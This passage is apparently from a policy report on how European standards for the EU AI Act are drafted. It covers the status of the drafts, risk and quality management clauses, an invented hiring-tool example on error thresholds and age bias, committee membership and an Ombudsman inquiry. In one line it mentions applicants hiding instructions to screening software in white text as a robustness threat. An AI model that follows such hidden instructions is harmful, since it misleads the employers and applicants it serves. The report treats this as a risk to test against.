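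In July 2026, JTC 21 had 18 published documents and 35 in development, but many of them are not part of the Commission's request. The table lists the main ones that are.

| Subject (article of the Act) | Document | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (17) | EN 18286 | Cited on 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management (9) | prEN 18228 | In public enquiry from 7 May 2026 |
| Datasets (10) | prEN 18284 | In development in July 2026; due to go to the Commission by 15 June, before enquiry |
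| Bias (10) | prEN 18283 | Same as for datasets |
| Logging (12) | prEN 18229-1 | Out for comment by June 2026 |
| Logging (12) | prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | Enquiry ended on 10 February 2026; still in development in July |
| Transparency (13) | prEN 18229-2 | In development in July 2026 |
| Human oversight (14) | prEN 18229-3 | In development in July 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness (15) | Formerly prEN 18229-2 | Due to go to the Commission in February 2026; absent from the July list |
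| Cybersecurity (15) | prEN 18282 | Sent back for redrafting in late 2025; in development in July 2026 |
| Conformity assessment (43) | prEN 18285 | Enquiry planned for February 2026; still in development in July |

The enquiry on risk management was due to close at the end of July, but in Germany the comment period ran from 11 September to 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) entry. CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have announced the result of the vote. The iTeh catalogue lists a forecast publication date of 30 March 2027, so citation before the summer of 2027 seems unlikely.

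The status of the accuracy standard is the most puzzling. In February 2026 the general standard on accuracy and robustness was in its final working-group version. In Portail Qualité's July list, which covers only major documents, its old number belongs to a document on transparency, and no general standard on accuracy appears. The list does include a draft on evaluating computer vision, the branch of AI behind the melanoma app. JTC 21 may have renumbered the general draft. But a provider trying to work out what "appropriate" accuracy means had less to read than on almost any other subject.

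EN 18286 took 349 days from the start of its enquiry to citation, which gives a rough way to judge whether the remaining standards will arrive in time. At that pace, another draft would have to enter enquiry by 18 December 2026 for the Commission to cite it by 2 December 2027. A draft that passes its first vote could move faster, because it can skip the formal vote. A contested draft, on bias for instance, could easily take longer. Even a citation in November 2027 would be of little use to a provider that needs months to rebuild its testing around the standard.

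### Why the work took so long

The Commission attributes the delay to a shortage of technical expertise, and a good deal of evidence supports this. In December 2025 JTC 21 was still appealing for more contributions to the datasets draft and had just relaunched the editorial team for conformity assessment. CEN and CENELEC do not pay the experts, who work at their own or their employers' expense. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026) told a CEN-CENELEC event that only "professional" standardisers can afford to take part. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the Copenhagen meeting, so the shortage was probably of people able to spend weeks writing, not of attendees. The small drafting group did not fix this because its members came from the experts who were already busy.

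The Commission has a reason to favour an explanation that leaves out its own part in the delay. It requested standards for a law that was still changing, waited 21 months to review all the drafts together, and replaced the request ten weeks before the deadline. The experts spent some of their time rewriting what they had already written.

The subject was also new. Product safety has a well-tested method for assessing risk, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity. JTC 21 based the risk management draft on that method but had to extend it to fundamental rights, and the draft includes an annex on deciding when an interference with a right is acceptable. An engineer can estimate how often a press will crush a hand, but has no comparable record of how badly an unfair rejection hurts a job applicant. The committee also could not simply adopt an international standard after the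 Commission ruled out ISO/IEC 42001 for quality management.

The order in which the drafts progressed mostly fits this account. Quality management, which resembles what firms already do under other product laws, came first, and datasets and bias were among the last. Cybersecurity is an exception, because it is an established field with many existing standards, yet its draft needed extensive rewriting after the Commission found faults in it. Fundamental rights probably explain why some drafts were later than others, but not why they were all late.

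The consensus rule also slowed the work. In late 2025 the risk management group was working through more than 400 requests to reconsider its decisions. Most of the delay came before the voting stages. For EN 18286, 29 months passed between the Commission's first request and the start of the enquiry, and less than nine between then and adoption, even with a failed vote. Skipping the formal vote shortens only the second period, while the strict time limits for resolving comments that JTC 21 adopted in Copenhagen apply to the first.

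There is no public evidence that companies deliberately delayed the standards, although the delay gave them sixteen more months without the duties. Until the Commission's proposal of November 2025, a provider without a standard to follow still faced the duties on the original date and had to devise its own proof of compliance. Lobbying lawmakers directly for a later date would have been simpler than stalling eleven drafts.

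The suspicion is hard to rule out, though, because CEN and CENELEC keep their working documents internal, and their code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about one another. Now that the dates are fixed, firms have less reason to stall, unless they expect lawmakers to postpone the duties again.

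## What do the AI Act's standards ask engineers to do?

Most of these documents require a provider to make a decision, record the reasons for it, test the system against it and keep the results. They rarely specify the result the system must achieve. This is clearest in the two most advanced texts, EN 18286 on quality management, which the Commission has cited, and prEN 18228 on risk management, which is still a draft. JTC 21 keeps its drafts confidential until public enquiry, so outsiders know several of the other standards mainly from their published scopes.

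### EN 18286: how the firm must work

Article 17 requires a quality management system, which consists of the policies, job assignments, procedures and records a firm uses to control its own work. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), the draft that went to public enquiry in October 2025, turns that duty into clauses. CEN and CENELEC revised the draft and retitled some clauses before adoption, so details of the final standard may differ.

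The draft defines quality as fulfilling regulatory requirements. In ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, quality also includes meeting customers' expectations. The difference matters for hiring software, where the customer is the employer but the person at risk is the applicant.

Article 17 lists thirteen elements, and the draft has a clause for each. The table combines the two elements on design and development.

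| Element of Article 17 | Clause | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance strategy | 4.4 | Work out which requirements apply and how it will show that it meets them |
| Technical specifications | 4.4.3 | Choose cited standards, common specifications, other standards or its own solutions, and justify the last two with evidence |
| Record-keeping | 4.5 | Keep version-controlled documents, written for auditors |
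| Accountability | 5.3 | Assign responsibilities, including at top management level |
| Resources | 7.1 | Plan staff, knowledge, infrastructure, security of supply and time |
| Communication | 7.3 | Have procedures for dealing with authorities, and tell customers about faults |
| Risk management | 8.1 | Run a risk management system for each AI system |
| Design and development | 8.3 | Turn legal requirements into features that engineers can build and check |
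| Testing and validation | 8.4 | Write test plans that include pass marks |
| Data management | 8.5 | Document how it acquires, labels, stores and deletes data |
| Post-market monitoring | 9.4 | Collect and review experience from use after the sale |
| Serious incidents | 9.5 | Have procedures for reporting them |

Some of these clauses do little more than refer to other standards. Clause 8.1 requires a risk management system and adds that the provider can use prEN 18228 for it. The clause on testing refers to prEN 18229-2 for how to test accuracy. A firm that follows EN 18286 fully would still have to look elsewhere for how to manage risk and test accuracy.

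Clauses 8.3 and 8.4 come closest to an engineer's daily work. The provider first states the system's intended purpose, then translates the law into "AI system requirements", which have to be complete, unambiguous, possible to check and consistent with one another. For software that ranks job applicants, one requirement might be to work equally well on CVs in every language the employer accepts. The provider writes specifications to meet the requirements and tests the system against them. Each test plan must contain "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results and describe the test conditions in enough detail for someone else to repeat the test.

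The draft distinguishes verification, which checks a system against its specification, from validation, which also checks that the specification suits the purpose. Suppose a hiring tool is specified to agree with an employer's past decisions 95% of the time. A tool that does so passes verification, but it ought to fail validation if those decisions were unfair. The provider has to complete validation before selling the system and before releasing even minor modifications, and decides for itself how often to repeat it.

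Many hiring tools depend on a model that another company trained. The tool's provider must choose its suppliers by documented criteria, monitor them, and keep what they supply "within the control of its quality management system". A ten-person firm that rents a large language model online can test each new version, but it can hardly inspect how the developer trained it. The draft leaves it to the firm to define how much control to apply.

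Consulting the people a system affects is only recommended. The provider "should consider" it, although in an example under the same clause it is "essential to consult workers" when a system manages or recruits them.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 did not qualify

Firms have been able to use ISO/IEC 42001 since 2023. It follows the Plan-Do-Check-Act cycle, in which an organisation sets policies and goals, carries them out, reviews the outcome and corrects what went wrong. The EN 18286 draft adapts its clauses on top management, quality policy and quality objectives from ISO/IEC 42001, and an annex shows how the two documents correspond.

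The European Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17, telling the Ombudsman that the standard and the Act differ in their overall objective and their concept of risk. ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad, and the organisation judges it against its own objectives. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A vendor of hiring software could reasonably fill its ISO/IEC 42001 risk list with lawsuits, bad publicity and a delayed launch. Under the AI Act, the list has to start with possible harms to applicants. The draft standard prEN 18228 expressly excludes risks to the organisation itself.

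ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an assessment of a system's consequences for individuals and society, so the contrast is less sharp in practice. But unlike the Act, the standard does not make the sale of a product depend on an acceptable result.

In early 2026, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 circulated ISO/IEC 42001 for adoption as an ordinary European standard and stressed in its newsletter that the standard was not meant to become a harmonised one. A firm that follows the standard gains no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, even if an auditor has certified the firm.

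*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification of AI risks for use in audits, makes a different criticism, that ISO/IEC 42001 covers whether an organisation has the right policies and procedures but not how a model behaves under test. Much of this criticism also applies to EN 18286, which goes further by requiring pass marks for tests but lets the provider choose them.

### prEN 18228: from hazard to remaining risk

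The draft prEN 18228 describes how to run the risk management system that Article 9 requires for each high-risk AI system. The text in the iTeh Standards catalogue takes several terms from medical device standards.

The process begins with a policy for setting acceptability criteria, which the provider will later use to judge whether a remaining risk is small enough. The draft has separate procedures for setting criteria for individual risks and for all the remaining risks taken together. The provider also needs competent staff, a plan for the work and a file for the records.

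Risk analysis starts from the system's intended purpose and its reasonably foreseeable misuse, whether deliberate or accidental. For instance, an employer might use a tool built for hiring warehouse workers to select managers. The provider then identifies the features of the system that affect risk. These include how autonomously it acts and how much its behaviour changes in use, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study of systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement.

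The next task is to identify hazards, or potential sources of harm, and trace how each could lead to harm. In a hiring tool, the hazard might be training data that contains few people who took career breaks. The harm would be that a qualified parent returning to work loses the chance of a job because the tool gives the application a low score and no recruiter opens it.

For each such chain, the provider estimates how probable and how severe the harm is. The severity of harm to fundamental rights depends on the nature and strength of the harm, the number of people it reaches and whether anyone can undo it. It also depends on whether the people at risk are under 18 or especially exposed. The EN 18286 draft, which takes its definition of severity from the risk management draft, notes that severity need not be a number. Two competent teams could rate the harm to the same rejected applicant as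 "moderate" and "serious" without either making an error.

The provider compares each estimate with its criteria and tests the system. Article 9 requires the provider to define the metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" before testing. Tests in real-world conditions take place where customers will use the system and may need participants' consent.

If a risk is too high, Article 9 requires the provider to reduce it in a set order. The provider must first remove or reduce the risk through design, as far as this is technically feasible, and cannot put a warning in the manual instead. It then adds controls, such as a human check, for risks it cannot remove. Finally, it gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

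The residual risk is the risk that remains after these measures. The provider evaluates it for each hazard and then for the system as a whole, because several small risks can add up to a large one. After the sale, the provider keeps collecting information and may have to repeat the process. Logs help with this, and a separate draft standard, prEN ISO/IEC 24970, covers which events an AI system should record.

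Frequent changes to a system make this cycle harder to run. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk AI agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts after release in ways the provider cannot trace. A provider cannot evaluate a system's residual risk without knowing how the system has changed.

The process does not set the level of risk at which the provider may stop. The scope of prEN 18228 requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but also states that the document "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The wording closely follows the scope of ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. Makers of medical devices also have product standards that specify numerical limits for some risks, such as how much electric current may leak from a machine into a patient, but nobody has written an equivalent for hiring software.

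### An invented example: one hiring tool, two limits

In an invented example, a hiring tool screens 10,000 applicants, 3,000 of them qualified, and wrongly rejects 180 (6%) of the qualified ones. Two providers sell identical versions of the tool, follow prEN 18228 and have the same test result.

Provider A studied the most careful recruiters, found that they wrongly reject about 5% of qualified applicants, and set its limit at 5%. Under that limit, the tool may reject at most 150 qualified people, so A cannot sell it yet. Provider B studied ordinary recruiters, who wrongly reject about 10%, and set its limit at 10%. That limit allows the tool to reject up to 300 qualified people, so B may put it on the market if it meets the Act's other requirements.

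Provider A works through the controls in order. It retrains the model on better data, which cuts wrong rejections from 180 to 160 and brings the rate to 5.3%. It can't find another improvement, so it adds a control: a recruiter reads the rejected applications that came closest to the cut-off. This recovers another 20 people and brings the rate to 4.7%. After months of extra work, A can sell its tool, which competes with B's unimproved and probably cheaper one.

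Both limits are objective in the standard's sense, because each provider has evidence for its figure, wrote it down in advance and applied it consistently. The providers disagree over whether software should match the average recruiter or the best one. The process in prEN 18228 requires each firm to answer that question but gives neither answer priority.

If the Commission cites the standard in its present form, B would be presumed to conform with Article 9, and an authority that thought 10% too lax would have to prove it. Its one argument under the draft would be that providers must take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art when they decide whether a system is fit for sale. If most rival tools wrongly rejected 3%, a limit of 10% would be hard to defend. But the authority would need comparable figures from rivals, and firms that each choose their own metrics and test data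 will not produce them. The Commission could instead cite the standard with a restriction on the clause about acceptability criteria, as it did for the weak clauses of EN 18031. Every provider would then have to justify its limit without the presumption of conformity.

### Accuracy and robustness

A provider would have to measure the 6% that the example assumes. Someone must decide which applicants were qualified, and experienced recruiters often disagree. The provider also needs enough test cases. With 3,000 qualified applicants, a measured rate of 6% means that the true rate probably lies between about 5.2% and 6.9%, entirely above A's limit. With 300 qualified applicants and 18 wrong rejections, the range would be roughly 4% to 9%, and A could not tell whether the tool passed. A common way to estimate such a range is bootstrapping, in which a program draws many random test sets from the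 same data and records how much the score varies.

The general draft on accuracy that was missing from July's list is numbered prEN 18229-4, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a listing by StandICT.eu, an EU-funded project that follows standards work. The German project for the draft began on 4 August 2026, according to DIN's entry of the same name, and this may explain why the draft was not listed in July. The draft's title no longer mentions robustness, which presumably needs a separate document.

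StandICT.eu's listing describes the accuracy draft as "not specific to any particular sector", so the draft is unlikely to set a numerical threshold. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expected the earlier version to explain how to select, measure and validate metrics and what to document, and to let the provider decide what score was good enough. Supporting documents on particular tasks would not change this. For example, prEN ISO/IEC 23282 explains how to choose, carry out and interpret evaluations of software that processes language, such as a CV reader. It would help A and B agree on the 6%, but not on whether 6% is good enough.

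Robustness means that performance stays stable when conditions change. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that the idea is too vague to test until the provider has decided which aspect of performance must stay stable and which changes it must withstand. These decisions depend on the use, the data and the type of model. A hiring tool, for example, might need to handle badly scanned CVs or applicants who hide instructions to the software in white text.

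Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of medical software to show how much the answers can differ. Both systems use the same broad kind of neural network to find disease in images. One looks for kidney cancer in tissue samples, and its developers tested it against six kinds of attack in which someone slightly alters an image to fool the software. The other looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Its developers trained it on images from a hospital in China and tested it on American ones to see whether it worked on a different population. Both studies measured how much worse the system became at telling sick from healthy cases, but a test from one would have revealed little about the danger that mattered in the other.

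A general standard could handle this by listing methods and explaining when to use each. The Commission seems to expect this, since its request calls for at least a range of technical options that providers can assess against their system's purpose. Tamponi and colleagues found that the existing and planned documents fell short. The one international text on robustness that CEN and CENELEC had adopted was a general overview, limited to neural networks. It groups methods as statistical, which measure how far performance drops; formal, which prove properties mathematically; and empirical, which rely on experiment and expert judgement. An engineer would still have to choose the test, the metric and how large a drop in performance to accept.

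Tamponi et al. and Uberti-Bona Marin et al. based their criticism on published scopes and work plans, not on the confidential drafts, so the finished standards could turn out more detailed than they feared. But a more detailed list of methods would not define an acceptable score, and nothing in the later scopes suggests that JTC 21 intends to define one.

### Bias

Article 10 of the Act requires providers to examine their data for bias and take steps to prevent and reduce it. *Standardised bias?*, a commentary on the role of standards bodies, notes that the Act leaves much of the technical detail to these bodies. JTC 21 has divided that detail between two drafts. prEN 18284 provides ways to measure whether a dataset is representative, relevant, complete and correct. prEN 18283 covers bias from the data or from design choices in the algorithm. The German standards body has listed a November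 2026 draft edition of prEN 18283, so it appears to have reached the public comment stage.

According to DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) entry, the draft standard prEN 18283 covers only bias that the provider and the deployer do not want, judged by their own specification of the system. If a provider's specification tells a hiring tool to prefer unbroken employment histories, the tool will disadvantage parents who took time off, most of them women, and the provider could argue that it is working as intended. Discrimination law would still apply to the employer, and the words "in the context of the AI Act" in the draft's scope may narrow the loophole, but the provider still writes the specification from which the bias work starts.

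An overall score is not enough, as the invented hiring tool shows. Suppose that 2,400 of the 3,000 qualified applicants are under 50 and 600 are 50 or older. The tool wrongly rejects 108 of the younger group, or 4.5%, and 72 of the older group, or 12%. The total is still 180 people, or 6%, which is within Provider B's limit of 10%, but the rate for older applicants exceeds that limit. Whether B may sell the tool depends on whether the limit applies to each group separately.

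The Act's documentation rules require providers to report accuracy for the specific groups on whom they intend the system to be used, so B would probably have to report the 12%. These rules don't set a maximum gap between groups. An existing specification on reducing unwanted bias, published by ISO/IEC (2024) and adopted in Europe, puts acceptance criteria in the first stage of a project, before engineers design anything. This order matters because a team that has already seen the 12% will be tempted to choose a limit of 15%.

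### Should a standard contain the number?

The argument for thresholds is that *acceptable* has no common meaning if each provider defines it, and an inspector cannot verify compliance with a limit that nobody has stated. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical method for certifying AI systems, observes that no major regulatory framework has defined acceptable risk in measurable terms or explained how to verify it. It also cites the legal scholar Martin Ebers, who argues that most providers certify themselves without independent technical scrutiny. Self-certification makes the lack of a threshold more serious, because provider B would be judging its own 10% limit, which an outside examiner might question.

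Provider A in the example also loses time and money because it chose the stricter limit. If customers cannot easily see the difference, the process gives a commercial advantage to firms that choose lenient criteria and document them well.

Bisconti and Galisai object that no single number makes sense in every sector, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also conclude that uniform thresholds cannot work. A committee that set a uniform threshold anyway would be making a political decision with little democratic authority.

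These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the objection applies to a single threshold for all AI, not to a threshold for CV screening or melanoma detection. The sector standards that Bisconti and Galisai propose could set such thresholds. Their standard for automated driving, for example, would connect general robustness testing with existing vehicle safety rules. Tamponi and colleagues propose a similar second layer, along with a public repository where providers could share test methods, so that the guidance keeps up with the technology. But someone still has to write these standards, and JTC 21 has not yet finished the first layer. Setting a threshold for CV screening would also require agreement on how to measure who is qualified.

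The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards supports parts of both arguments about the hiring tool. The test is reproducible, since another laboratory with the same data would also find 6%, but the verdict is "fail" at one firm and "pass" at the other. The criterion against arbitrary choices therefore favours setting a numerical limit. However, the checklist also warns against interpreting the law, and a committee that fixed the acceptable rate of wrongly rejected applicants would be interpreting the word "acceptable" in Article 9.

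EN 18286 has clauses on the firm's competence and resources, which the checklist discourages, but the Commission cited it anyway. It had little choice, because Article 17 is about the firm. Article 9 requires both a process and an acceptable residual risk at the end of it. Article 15 requires the system itself to be accurate, so an accuracy standard made up only of procedures would be the hardest to reconcile with the checklist.

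A general standard could still narrow the provider's choice without setting a universal number. It could require the provider to fix the limit before testing, justify it against the best available alternative, count the whole margin of error and apply the limit to every group it reports on. In the invented example, provider B would then fail its own 10% limit, because the tool wrongly rejects 12% of older qualified applicants. The standard could also require the provider to print the limit in the instructions for use, next to the accuracy figures the Act already requires there, so that an employer could compare A's 5% with B's 10%.

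## Who writes the AI Act's standards, and who is missing?

National standards bodies appoint the experts who write the AI Act's standards, and the public cannot look up who employs them. Those experts could decide, for example, whether a hiring tool must meet its limit on wrongful rejections for older applicants as a separate group. Two counts of the members of JTC 21, the committee writing the standards, were made within a few months of each other, and only one showed a business majority.

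### How a person joins

Anyone who wants to help draft the standards has to go through their country's standards body, such as DIN in Germany. That body runs a national committee that follows JTC 21, and it can appoint committee members to JTC 21's working groups, which do the drafting. Experts in a working group speak for themselves and look for consensus, and only the national bodies vote. Since a 2022 amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) has allowed only the national bodies' representatives to accept a Commission request or adopt the resulting standard.

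Foreign companies can take part through their European offices. A company with offices in several countries can seek seats through several national bodies, while a charity with one office usually has only one way to join.

Taking part is expensive for experts or their employers. Attending the quality management group's London meeting required a fare, a hotel and a free week. A company that sells AI can treat the expense as preparation for compliance, but a small charity has to take the money from its other work. Some national bodies also charge for a place on their committees. Alejandro Moledo del Río of the European Disability Forum told a European Economic and Social Committee hearing in March 2026 that civil society groups face financial barriers and people with disabilities face accessibility barriers. Both kinds of barrier are worst at national level, where most experts have to start.

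The European Commission's non-voting observers, formally called "European Counsellors", may comment in plenary, working group and task group meetings. According to the Commission, they also sit in JTC 21's strategic advisory group and in a forum on how the standards fit together, so they hear about most disputes before a draft is finished.

### Two counts of the committee

In January 2025, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported that 55% of 143 JTC 21 members came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society.

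In its answer, the Commission cited a survey that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness launched on 14 March 2025. Some 146 of the 195 eligible participants responded. Civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half.

The campaigners' and the survey's results are closer than they sound. By the campaigners' figures, about 64 of the 143 members, or 45%, did not come from companies or consultancies. In the survey, a similar group made up more than 50%, and differences in method could easily explain the gap.

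One difference is who counts as "independent". An engineer who has left a large technology company and now advises clients alone might choose that label in a questionnaire, while an outside researcher would probably classify the same person as a consultant. Moving eight of the 143 members from consultant to independent would raise the non-business share from 45% to just over 50%.

The 49 people who did not respond could also change the result. If the survey found the smallest possible majority, 74 of 146 respondents, the four groups' share of all 195 participants would be between 38%, if none of the 49 belonged to them, and 63%, if all did. The campaigners' 45% falls within that range. The campaigners also counted fewer people at an earlier date, and they had to work out affiliations themselves because JTC 21's membership list shows only which national body appointed each expert.

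The survey's headline result does not refute the campaigners' other figure, because it groups ministry officials, professors and self-employed advisers with civil society. Business could lack a majority while civil society still held fewer than one seat in ten. The breakdown that would settle this is on CEN and CENELEC's online platform, which requires a login. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no official statistics of its own.

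CEN's wider reporting has a similar weakness. Its annual report on Regulation 1025/2012 covers the representation of small firms, but much of the data comes from an online survey of the national bodies, which are responsible for involving those firms (CEN, 2026).

Both counts also give every member equal weight. In a group that works by consensus, someone who attends every meeting and offers ready-to-use wording will have more influence than several people who occasionally join a call. Attendance records and lists of who submitted text would be better evidence of influence, but CEN and CENELEC do not publish them.

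### The groups that the EU funds

Regulation 1025/2012 requires the standards organisations to encourage participation by small firms, consumers, and environmental and social interests. The EU funds one European organisation for each. The table gives the European Commission's figures for the average annual grant, which covers work on all standards, not only AI standards.

| Organisation | Represents | Average annual grant | Role in JTC 21 |
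|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small and medium-sized firms | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group; co-chairs the inclusiveness task group |
| Environmental Coalition on Standards (ECOS) | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly monitors the work |
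| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | Workers | €366,000 | Chairs the inclusiveness task group; active in several working groups |

The grants total about €4.2 million a year and cover subjects from toys to building materials. The Commission has separately funded projects to help civil society and small firms follow AI standards. Several groups outside this scheme also take an active part, including 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online; Equinet, a network of national equality bodies; and the Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit.

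SBS appears to have the strongest position because it leads the working group that wrote EN 18286. But the leader of a working group, called the convenor, runs the meetings and is supposed to be neutral. The convenor can give an objection more time but cannot add a clause alone.

It is hard to tell whether the funded groups have changed any of the texts. The Commission gave the Ombudsman a list of their grants, posts and activities, but no example of a clause that one of them had altered. One possible sign of their influence is the example about consulting workers in the enquiry draft of EN 18286, which a trade union might well have requested. But the AI Act already requires employers to inform workers before using high-risk AI on them, so the drafters may have added the example without being asked. The working papers would show who proposed it, but they are confidential.

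### What participants find difficult

A Commission evaluation of the regulation, published in June 2025, found that EU money mostly covered the funded groups' costs and that these groups had become more active over time. They still struggled with long procedures, the expense, the governance of the standards organisations and a shortage of skilled people. They also thought patchy participation at national level reduced their influence at European level.

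ANEC and the other funded groups have no vote of their own. An ANEC expert may persuade a working group to require separate error rates for each age group, but the national bodies then vote on the text. In a country whose committee has no consumer representative, nobody may speak up for the clause when the committee decides how to vote.

*European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), based on interviews with 23 companies, also describes an imbalance among companies. Large firms can spare staff for committee work, while small ones mostly cannot. This suggests that counting "industry" as one bloc hides a division. A start-up that sells one hiring tool and a multinational with full-time standards staff will want different things from a documentation clause, because the paperwork costs the start-up far more per sale. The interviews don't cover charities or patients' groups, on which there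 is much less research.

### The complaint to the Ombudsman

On 16 July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and make consultants name their clients. It also asked for public minutes and working documents, and a better balance of interests. It based these requests on the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, which advise on policy.

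In May 2025 it had asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of the working group that SBS leads. The Commission replied in August that it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and had no documents showing affiliations. EU law on access to documents covers only documents that an institution holds. Five AI Office officials can log in to JTC 21's folders, but the folders are on a platform owned by CEN and ISO. The officials can therefore read committee papers that the public cannot obtain from the Commission.

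The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September 2025 with thirteen questions and a request to inspect documents. She wrote in the opening letter that the committee would have to make "broader discretionary choices" affecting fundamental rights, as well as technical ones. She also questioned the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for the content of the standards or how the organisations produced them, which seemed hard to reconcile with the James Elliott ruling.

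In its reply of 12 February 2026, the Commission accepted responsibility for monitoring the work and checking the result, but defended the confidentiality of drafts, minutes and experts' contributions. It argued that the court ruling on free access does not extend to these documents because a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Commission cites it. It also argued that disclosing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, so the law obliged it to refuse. It pointed to the public enquiry and the formal objection procedure as safeguards.

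The commercial argument has some merit for drafts. Fortuna (2024), reporting for Euronews, called the sale of standards a lucrative business for the bodies that publish them, and a leaked final draft could replace a purchase. The argument is much weaker for a list of employers, which could not replace a standard. The Commission had earlier also cited the protection of personal data, but CEN and CENELEC could publish the number of experts from each type of organisation without naming anyone. They already have such figures from the 2025 survey.

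Timing is also a problem for the Commission's position, because the working group has made its main choices by the time a draft reaches the enquiry. Outsiders see the comments and minutes that explain those choices only if someone inside is free to share them. In its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), ETUC could only advise readers who wanted details of a draft to contact their national standards body.

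The Commission considered industry's central role reasonable, saying that turning legal requirements into specifications takes highly technical people and that private firms are the standards' main users. This is persuasive for much of the work, since a committee without engineers who have tested a large model would write tests that nobody could run. It is less persuasive for choices such as how many qualified applicants a tool may wrongly reject, because the engineers' employers gain from a lenient limit and applicants have as much right to a say.

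The Commission also rejected the expert-group rules as a model. It reasoned that experts in those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude every firm that makes AI systems. But the Commission's rules require that declaration from people appointed in a personal capacity. Representatives of companies and other organisations can also join the groups, and they must appear in the EU's register of lobbyists instead. A similar rule for JTC 21 would let a software firm's engineer keep taking part and make that participation public. The Commission did say that the effect of wider disclosure on CEN and CENELEC's business model would need to be assessed first.

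In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Ombudsman Anjinho wrote that the Commission's reply had clarified its oversight but left the question of transparency unresolved. The Court of Justice had ruled on finished standards and had not considered whether the public also has an overriding interest in agendas, minutes and lists of participants. Anjinho asked for a meeting before 16 June to find out what legal means the Commission could use to demand more openness.

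The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). Anjinho concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that its review of the standards was meaningful, and that it was working to increase civil society's participation. The Ombudsman nevertheless encouraged the Commission to use its means to get the standards bodies to open up their procedures, and made a series of suggestions. The office announced the outcome on 27 November in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

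The Ombudsman supported the campaigners' argument about openness, but an Ombudsman's suggestions do not bind the Commission, so the campaigners gained no right to see documents. The Commission has some leverage through its requests for standards. Its request for the AI standards already requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have brought in small firms and civil society. A future request could require them to publish that report and list the experts' affiliations by category.

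### Rewriting the 2012 regulation

The Commission proposed a replacement for Regulation 1025/2012 on 6 October 2026 (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026). The proposal would strengthen the duty of European and national standards organisations to secure effective participation by small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities. It would also add transparency and accountability requirements and create repositories where people can read harmonised standards for free (EUbusiness, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*, 2026). Extending the duty to national bodies would address the weak point that the funded groups and the European Disability Forum both identified.

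Much of the rest concerns speed. The Commission wants to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four. It would set clearer deadlines, let other standards organisations contribute when a need is urgent or specialised, and allow interim documents to support conformity before a full standard is ready. Common specifications would remain a fallback. Writing for OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open technology, Adach (2026) welcomed the plan in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* and expects open-source communities to benefit.

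Wide participation usually slows agreement because more interests must be reconciled. ANEC warned before the proposal appeared that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness or transparency. If an interim document brings legal benefits, a small group working quickly could influence firms' practice before most outsiders have read the text. JTC 21's dispute over its small drafting group in October 2025 was an early example of the conflict between speed and participation.

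SMEunited, which represents small businesses in Brussels, warned that the proposed EU standardisation regulation could reduce their role to supporting EU legislation, according to EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026). On 3 December, SMEunited, SBS and the European Builders Confederation welcomed the proposal's aims in SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) but called for stronger representation of small firms.

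Others would change what goes to the committees. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, proposed in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) that the law list subjects on which standards may not be used to support EU legislation, such as defining ethical values or fundamental rights. Moledo del Río went further at the March hearing and asked for an accountable body with balanced representation to develop the standards that the Commission requests. Under BEUC's rule, lawmakers would have to settle more of the hard questions themselves, perhaps including what counts as an acceptable interference with a right. They avoided doing so in the AI Act, and balanced committees would be a poor substitute for their decisions. But a rule that kept fundamental rights out of standards would leave each provider to interpret those rights alone, with even less public scrutiny than JTC 21 receives.

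The European Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal and may change it. JTC 21 will almost certainly finish the standards that providers need by December 2027 under the existing rules.

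## How are the rules for the most capable models filled in?

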